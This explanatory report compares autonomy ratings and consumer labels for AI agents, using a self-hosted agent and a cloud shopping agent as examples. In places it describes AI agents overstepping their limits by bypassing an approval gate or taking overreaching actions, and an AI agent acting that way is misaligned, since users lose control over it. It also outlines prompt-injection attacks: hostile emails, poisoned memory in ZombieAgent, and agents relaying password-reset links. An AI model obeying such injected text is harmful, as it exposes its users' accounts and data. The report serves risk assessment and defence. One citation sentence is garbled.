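Even those figures depend on what counts as a flaw. Steinberger's team rejects reports that only describe the agent doing what it was built to do, such as running commands. That is sensible for developers looking for bugs, but a user can still lose files when an agent working as designed runs the wrong command. His team also has a stake in which reports count as invalid.

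Other counts use different units. Kaspersky mentions an audit from late January 2026 that found 512 vulnerabilities. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) found 521 weaknesses in 180 problems reported on GitHub, a code-sharing site, because one problem could involve several weaknesses. Trail of Bits confirmed 24 vulnerabilities in its audit, two rated high and none critical. Adding these numbers would count some problems more than once.

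The number of known flaws also grows with the number of people looking for them. Stanislav Fort, in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, says his company's AI system helped find and fix 15 flaws in a couple of weeks. OpenClaw did not become less safe during those weeks, even though its count of known flaws rose. Outsiders can't search a closed cloud agent's code in the same way, and its provider may fix a problem without announcing it.

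Official warnings are good reasons to update or restrict an agent, but they don't include estimates of how many users will suffer a loss. Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, issued an advisory on OpenClaw flaws in February 2026. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) cites joint guidance in which authorities from several countries describe autonomous agent frameworks as critical routes for attack.

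A fair comparison would need the share of users harmed and the severity of the harm. Suppose a self-hosted agent has 500 published flaws and a million users, of whom 1,000 lose data in a year, while a cloud agent has 10 published flaws and 100 million users, of whom 200,000 lose data in a year. The cloud agent has far fewer published flaws, but its users are twice as likely to lose data (2 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000). These numbers are invented because nobody has published the real ones for OpenClaw and ChatGPT Agent. The comparison would also have to account for what people use each agent to do.

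### H and C at the same level

H and C are both at Level 4 on Gartner's scale. The table shows how each harm applies to them, assuming H uses a cloud model.

| Harm | H | C |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to local files | Can overwrite any document | None |
| Stolen credentials | Passwords and tokens on the laptop | Access to one shopping account |
| Exposed control page | Possible if H has one and its user exposes it | No page for the user to expose |
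| Malicious add-ons | Could run programs on the laptop | None |
| Missed updates | User has to install them | Provider installs them |
| Data held by a provider | Text that H sends to the model | Requests, browsing and orders |
| Breach affecting many users | At the model's provider, or through a flaw in H's software | At C's provider |
| Changes without consent | Attacker could alter settings | Provider could alter the agent |
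| Stopping and repair | User, at the laptop | Provider stops C, and the shop may give a refund |

C and H have the same autonomy level, so the rating doesn't show any of these differences. Someone whose laptop holds the only copy of a thesis has a strong reason to choose C. Someone who wants as few companies as possible to hold their data might prefer H, but only with a local model, because otherwise H sends private text to a provider too.

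The harms also need different remedies. Backups would help H's user recover an overwritten spreadsheet but would not help with a stolen password. A spending limit on the shopping account would reduce the loss from C's worst mistake, while H's user would gain more from running H in a virtual machine with access to only a few folders.

### C with a mailbox and permanent memory

If C's user connects a mailbox so that C can track deliveries and write to shops, and also turns on a memory that never expires, C still acts without asking. It stays at Level 4 on Gartner's scale and L5 on Feng and colleagues', but the comparison with H changes considerably.

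Before, an attacker had to get C to visit a particular web page while it was shopping. Now the attacker can send an email and wait for C to read it. Radware's attack on the deep research agent worked this way. The mailbox also provides access to other accounts, because many websites reset forgotten passwords by emailing a link. An attacker could request a link for the user's online bank or social media account, then have C pass it on. Banks often require a second check, but many other sites don't.

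When ChatGPT Agent launched in July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that attackers might trick it into revealing private information and advised users to limit its permissions, according to the OECD's *OpenAI CEO Warns of ChatGPT Agent Data Disclosure Risks* (2025).

Permanent memory makes an attack last longer. If a web page misleads the original C, the effect on C should end with the task, though the user may already have bought the wrong kettle. If C had permanent memory, it could save the attacker's instruction and follow it weeks later during an unrelated purchase. Radware demonstrated something similar with ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT that used memory and connected accounts to keep its access. OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI patched the flaw in December 2025. It also claims that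 attackers had already stolen data, but an AI system wrote the entry, so that claim needs confirmation.

C still can't overwrite files or run programs on the laptop. But its provider now has access to years of correspondence, so a breach of the provider could expose much more than a list of orders. Repair is also harder, because the user has to disconnect the mailbox, delete the bad memory and secure any account whose password an attacker might have reset. Disconnecting the mailbox without clearing the memory could leave the attacker's instruction there for the next shopping task.

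The earlier estimate of C's expected loss was $30 a week, from one harmful action costing $30. If one in ten of those harmful actions involves the mailbox and costs $400, while the others still cost $30, C's expected loss rises to $67 a week (0.9 × $30 + 0.1 × $400). That is more than the $60 for H with a user who stops 70 per cent of its harmful actions. If H's user were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, H's expected loss would still be higher than C's, at $178 a week. C's would exceed $178 if each harmful action involving the mailbox cost more than $1,510.

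## Report the rating so that a user can act on it

A careful rating produces a long record of tools, permissions, approval settings and test results. Few users will read all of it, but the autonomy level alone omits facts that could change their decision, such as whether a mistake would affect a laptop or a shopping account. Several organisations have designed formats that give more detail than the level alone but less than the full record. Most report autonomy separately from access, and one also rates autonomy separately for each kind of action.

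### A level for each kind of action

The Security Autonomy Matrix is a template for companies that use AI agents in cybersecurity work, such as removing phishing emails from staff mailboxes. Its five levels are adapted from the driving scale. At L0 a person does all the work, and at L1 the agent only advises or drafts. At L2 the agent acts, but a person approves each action first. At L3 it acts within set limits, and a person handles the exceptions. At L4 it acts alone, and a person checks its work afterwards. L4 agents on Feng and colleagues' scale, unlike those on this one, still need approval for some actions.

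When the company gives an agent a job, it sets a separate autonomy level for each of five kinds of action, because the consequences of a mistake depend on the kind of action.

| Kind of action | Example | If the agent gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Searching a mailbox | Nothing changes, but private data may be exposed |
| Write | Disabling an account | The agent can reverse it once someone notices |
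| Send | Emailing a customer | Nobody can unsend the message |
| Spend | Committing money or paid computing credits | The budget may be gone before anyone looks |
| Delete | Purging old mail | The loss may be permanent |

One sample row covers an agent that clears out old firewall rules, which control the traffic a network lets through. The agent reads the rules at L4. Switching off a rule that nobody has used for 90 days is writing, rated L3 because anyone can switch the rule back on. Permanently removing a rule is deleting, rated L2, so an engineer approves each removal. A single level would be wrong for at least two of these three kinds of action.

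An action counts as writing only if the agent can undo it in the same system with the permissions it already has. If recovery would take a backup, the action counts as deleting, however good the backup is. The company records the backup separately, as a safeguard. Otherwise it could reclassify a dangerous action as writing just by adding a recovery system, and the label would be wrong if that system failed.

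By this rule, overwriting a spreadsheet counts as a deletion at L4 if H can't restore the old version itself, so H sometimes deletes without asking. A label stating that H "asks before deleting" would be accurate for the delete command but would mislead users about whether H can destroy their data without asking.

The template also has columns for who is accountable, who can approve or reverse an action, what harm remains possible, and when the decision expires. After the expiry date, anything above L2 drops to L2 until the accountable person renews it. Home users could also set expiry dates on the permissions they grant, since they may have forgotten them months later. The sample rows are invented, though, and the template includes no data on whether companies that use it have fewer accidents.

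There is some evidence that users want different levels of autonomy for different actions. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students do five tasks with OpenClaw and rate, from 1 to 5, how much they wanted it to ask before acting. The average rating was 4.65 for emailing a professor and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other four tasks, which included finding a file and planning a schedule. All 20 students named the lack of a confirmation step as the riskiest part of the email task. One had told OpenClaw to send the email once it was written, but still expected a chance to review it first.

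Checking an assignment before submission had the lowest average, although the researchers had designed it as the highest-stakes task. In that task, the agent only identified the right file, so the student could check its answer before submitting anything. Pochampally and colleagues suspect that the email caused more concern because it was irreversible and reached another person, but the tasks also differed in other ways, and the study can't separate the causes. Less visible actions also bothered some participants. Eight were surprised that OpenClaw had saved a schedule as a new file without telling them.

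### Access and independence on separate axes

Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, sorts agents into four "scopes". AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* illustrates them with an agent that arranges meetings:

- Scope 1, "no agency": the agent finds times when everyone is free, and the user books the meeting.
- Scope 2, "prescribed agency": it proposes a time and sends the invitations once the user approves.
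- Scope 3, "supervised agency": the user asks for a meeting, and the agent chooses a time and books it.
- Scope 4, "full agency": it reads the summary of an earlier meeting, finds that six people agreed to meet on Friday, and books a slot without a request from anyone.

AWS distinguishes autonomy from agency, which it uses to mean the actions an agent is permitted to take. But its scopes can't describe an agent with high autonomy and low agency, or the reverse, because both rise together from "none" in Scope 1 to "limited", "high" and "full" in Scope 4.

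Huang (2025), in the Cloud Security Alliance article *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, criticises this single line for mixing read and write access with autonomy. His example is an agent that monitors payments for fraud. It can only read, like a Scope 1 agent, but it starts its own investigations, like a Scope 4 agent. He also objects to calling read-only agents "no agency", since they still choose what to search for and could collect private data they shouldn't have.

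Huang proposes a grid. One axis shows whether the agent can read, write or do both, and the other shows whether a person approves most actions, approves only the high-risk ones, or reviews the work afterwards. On this grid, the fraud monitor has a different position from an agent that can change records but needs approval for each change.

Huang loses some of that clarity by multiplying the two axes into a risk score. Read-only access counts as 1, write-only as 2 and both as 3, while low, medium and high independence count as 1, 2 and 3. The fraud monitor scores 3 (1 × 3), and a write-only agent that always needs approval scores 2 (2 × 1). The fraud monitor therefore gets the higher risk score, although Huang argues in the same article that it is inherently less risky. The two agents' positions on the grid are consistent with his argument.

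H would score 6 on this grid because it can read and write but needs approval for some high-risk actions. C would score 9 because it can read and write without approval. Neither axis measures how much an agent can read or write.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) comes closer to measuring that. It gives each agent a profile of four scores from 0 to 5, for autonomy, efficacy (how much the agent can change its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter), the complexity of the goals it can pursue, and the range of tasks it can handle.

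| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy score, but AlphaGo can only affect a game, while Claude can operate a computer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use autonomy to judge how much supervision an agent needs and efficacy to judge how much risk it poses. They warn that new tools can change an agent's profile even if the underlying model stays the same.

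Like Gartner's levels, the efficacy score leaves out what an agent can read. Any agent that can only observe gets 0, however much private data it can read, so a consumer label needs a separate entry for read access. The scores for goals and generality are more useful for deciding whether an agent could do the job.

### Two classes at Stanford, and an authority statement

Stanford University classifies each AI system twice. One classification uses the three risk levels in its *Know Your Risks*, which are based on the sensitivity of the data, what the system can do with it, and how easily someone could reverse its actions. The other depends on where the agent works and who is exposed to it. An "individual agent" acts with one person's credentials and mainly serves that person. An "internal workflow agent" does university work, often with elevated privileges. An "external-facing agent" deals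 with people outside the university, such as applicants or patients.

The second classification helps staff choose the right safeguards. Stanford considers the main risk of individual agents to be sensitive data leaving the university, and the main risk of workflow agents to be a mistake repeated across many records, so two high-risk agents might need different safeguards.

H and C would both be individual agents. Stanford's risk levels are designed for university data, so a private buyer can't apply them directly, but its list of actions that should need human approval is easier to use. The list includes external communications, permission changes, spending, deletions and software releases. H asks for approval before only two of these, sending and deleting, and C asks before none.

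The consultant Gleb Tsipursky proposes something similar for US federal agencies in the FedScoop opinion piece *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*. He wants every AI agent the government buys to come with an "authority statement". It would list the agent's credentials, the networks and data it can reach, whether it can run code or contact outsiders, and which actions it can take without approval. Officials would have to approve any increase in that authority.

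This is a proposal, not government policy. A buyer can check each item in the statement against the agent's settings, whereas two careful raters may disagree about whether an agent is L3 or L4. But the statement omits how long the agent keeps running, who can stop it and which of its actions are reversible.

### Rating the risk directly

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, rates the risk of AI products to children and teenagers. According to its *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, researchers pose as teenagers to test products, using teen accounts where possible, with the protections switched on. They often repeat a prompt several times because the same model can give different answers.

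Common Sense Media rates risk as "minimal", "low", "moderate", "high" or "unacceptable", based on how likely each harm is and how serious it would be. A severe harm counts as high risk even if it is unlikely, and a negligible one counts as low risk even if the researchers expect it. Like ARC, it doesn't let good scores offset a severe failure. In October 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) rated ChatGPT "high risk" for teenagers and found the risks of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, unacceptable.

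A parent can act on those ratings without knowing anything about autonomy. But the ratings depend on the researchers' judgement as well as the test results. Some of the organisation's funding also comes from makers of products it evaluates, although it says it keeps full control over what it publishes.

Common Sense Media doesn't appear to have rated any product as an agent. The products it lists include chatbots, AI companions, an image generator and recommendation systems, and neither of the two categories in its method is specific to agents. Its rating of ChatGPT covers the chatbot, so parents can't assume it also applies to ChatGPT Agent, which can act on websites.

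Extending the method to agents would be harder than adding a category. Testers would have to give the agent accounts and files, then examine what it did to them as well as what it wrote. The result would also depend on the access they chose. H might deserve a different rating on an empty laptop than on one full of bank records, so a risk rating for an agent would have to specify the access the testers gave it.

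### Labels for H and C

The labels below use the L0 to L4 levels from the Security Autonomy Matrix. The agents, version number and dates are invented. The last column gives a decision that each line can inform.

| | H | C | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | L4: all files and mail | L4: websites and the shopping account | What to keep out of its reach |
| Write | L4: changes settings, installs programs | L4: changes the basket and account details | Whether to require approval for changes |
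| Send | L2: asks before sending | L4: submits web forms | Whether to let it contact people |
| Spend | No payment account | L4: buys without asking | What spending limit to set |
| Delete | L2 for removing files or mail, L4 for overwriting files | L4: removes items from the shopping account | Whether to set up backups first |
| Reach | Laptop and mailbox | One browser and one shopping account | Whether the worst loss is bearable |
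| Persistence | Runs all day | Stops after each task | Whether to close it when nobody is watching |
| Hosting | User's laptop | Provider's servers | Who will install updates and hold the data |
| What can be undone | File changes, if there is a backup, but not sent mail | Orders, if the shop accepts cancellations or returns | Which jobs to keep for a person |
| Who can stop it | User, at the laptop | User, through the provider's stop button, or the provider | Whether to use it while away from home |
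| Version and date | Version 2.1, default settings, 1 October 2026 | No version number, default settings, 1 October 2026 | Whether the rating still applies |

Before buying, a user will probably care most about reach, hosting and who can stop the agent, because these are hard to change later. Someone who travels without their laptop has reason to hesitate over H if it has to keep running at home. The lines for each kind of action are more useful during set-up. C's user might put only $50 on a prepaid card, so that C can still spend without asking but can't run up a large bill. H's user might require approval before H changes any existing file.

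The rater has to test these entries, because H's level for sending would be L4 if it could bypass its approval gate through the command line. If H's user pays for the AI model each time H calls it, H also spends money at L4, and the label should give the monthly spending cap.

Eleven lines are too many for a product listing, but one sentence could go above them. For H, it might be "Asks before sending or deleting, but can overwrite any file on your laptop." For C, it might be "Buys things from one shopping account without asking." Someone who read only that sentence would learn the most worrying thing the agent can do without review, which they couldn't learn from "L4" or "L5".

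### The case for one level

Supporters of a single level can point out that people might read it. Someone comparing ten agents could sort them by level in a few seconds, but with labels like the ones above, they would have to compare 110 entries. A level also fits on a settings button, and a reviewer can mention it in passing.

Detailed choices can overwhelm people. Pochampally and colleagues recommend permissions for each type of action, but warn that too many options may lead users to choose ones that are much too loose or too strict. In Yan's experiment, participants who set a rule for each kind of action blocked fewer of the assistant's overreaching actions than those who were asked to approve each action. Both examples concern settings, so they are only indirect evidence that people would ignore a detailed label.

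A short autonomy level for a software agent is useful only if readers understand it, and no published study appears to have tested whether ordinary people understand such levels. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* comes closest, because it based its three agents on levels from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale. But it measured participants' trust and privacy concerns, not their understanding of the levels.

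### What drivers make of automation levels

Researchers have studied the question for longer in cars. Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues, in *Consumer Confusion with Levels of Vehicle Automation*, proposed categories for consumers, who were confused about what the car does and what the driver must do. They then used surveys to compare how accurately people interpreted these categories and SAE International's six levels. Nobody seems to have done the same for a scale of AI agent autonomy.

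Drivers often overestimate what a partly automated car can do. AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey Finds Names of Automated Driving Systems Causing Confusion* reports that 40 per cent of 1,003 American drivers thought systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist could drive the car by themselves, but these systems need constant supervision.

A system's name can affect what people expect of it, even when the level is the same. *What's in a name?* (2020) describes a telephone survey of 2,005 drivers about five systems, all at SAE Level 2. Each driver heard two of the names and was asked what would be safe to do while the system was on. Drivers were most likely to consider other activities safe when the system was called "Autopilot". IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that drivers also don't always understand important information on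 the car's display.

These surveys suggest that an accurate level might not correct the impression left by a product's name. People might stop checking the work of an agent marketed as "Autopilot for your inbox", even with "L2" printed underneath. But the surveys tested names and displays, not level numbers, so they don't show that people misread "Level 2".

Users may still misunderstand a rating scale after it has been in use for years. Eight years after SAE's levels first appeared, *Self-Driving Tech Confuses Consumers* (Hope, 2022) reported a J.D. Power study that found public understanding of automated vehicles was still low and might be falling. Poor survey questions could account for some of the apparent confusion. *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (Streetsblog USA, 2021), an opinion piece about an earlier survey involving J.D. Power, argues that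 drivers can't be expected to know the standard's obscure wording and that even SAE's own chart oversimplifies Level 3.

Another difficulty is that drivers switch features on and off during a journey. *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2025) accepts that the SAE levels help regulators and manufacturers, but finds them of "limited practical value for drivers". It proposes a level that changes with the features in use. The SAE standard allows for some of this variation, because one system can have several features at different levels (*Unsafe At Any Level*, 2020).

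An agent could follow the same approach and show its current level on the screen. If the user turned off approval for sending, "asks before sending" would disappear immediately, whereas a label printed at purchase would still show it.

Testing labels for agents would be fairly cheap. Researchers could show one group "L4", a second group the sentence about H, and a third the full label. Each participant would answer practical questions, such as whether H could replace a spreadsheet without asking or whether closing an app on a phone would stop it. The researchers would compare how many questions each group answered correctly and how long it took. They should also include people who can see the full label but don't have to read it, because that is how most buyers would encounter it.

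### When to use one level

One level is enough when the user is choosing between modes of the same agent and its tools, accounts and files stay the same. Moving from L2 to L4 then means that the agent will stop asking for approval, and the user can decide whether that is acceptable. One level can also be enough when an agent has narrow access and treats every kind of action alike. Agent C is L4 for everything it can do, so "L4, one shopping account" gives most of the information in its full label.

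A single level is misleading when an agent's level varies by action. Listing only H's lowest level, L2, would hide the overwriting, and listing only its highest, L4, would hide the two approval gates. If a shop has room for only one level, the highest is the safer choice, because a buyer who expects more supervision than there is can lose files, while one who expects less may only choose another product. The shop should also name the action, as in "L4 for overwriting files".

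The shop should also name the scale, because a buyer who saw "L4" from both Feng and colleagues' scale and the Security Autonomy Matrix could reasonably think the two ratings agree.
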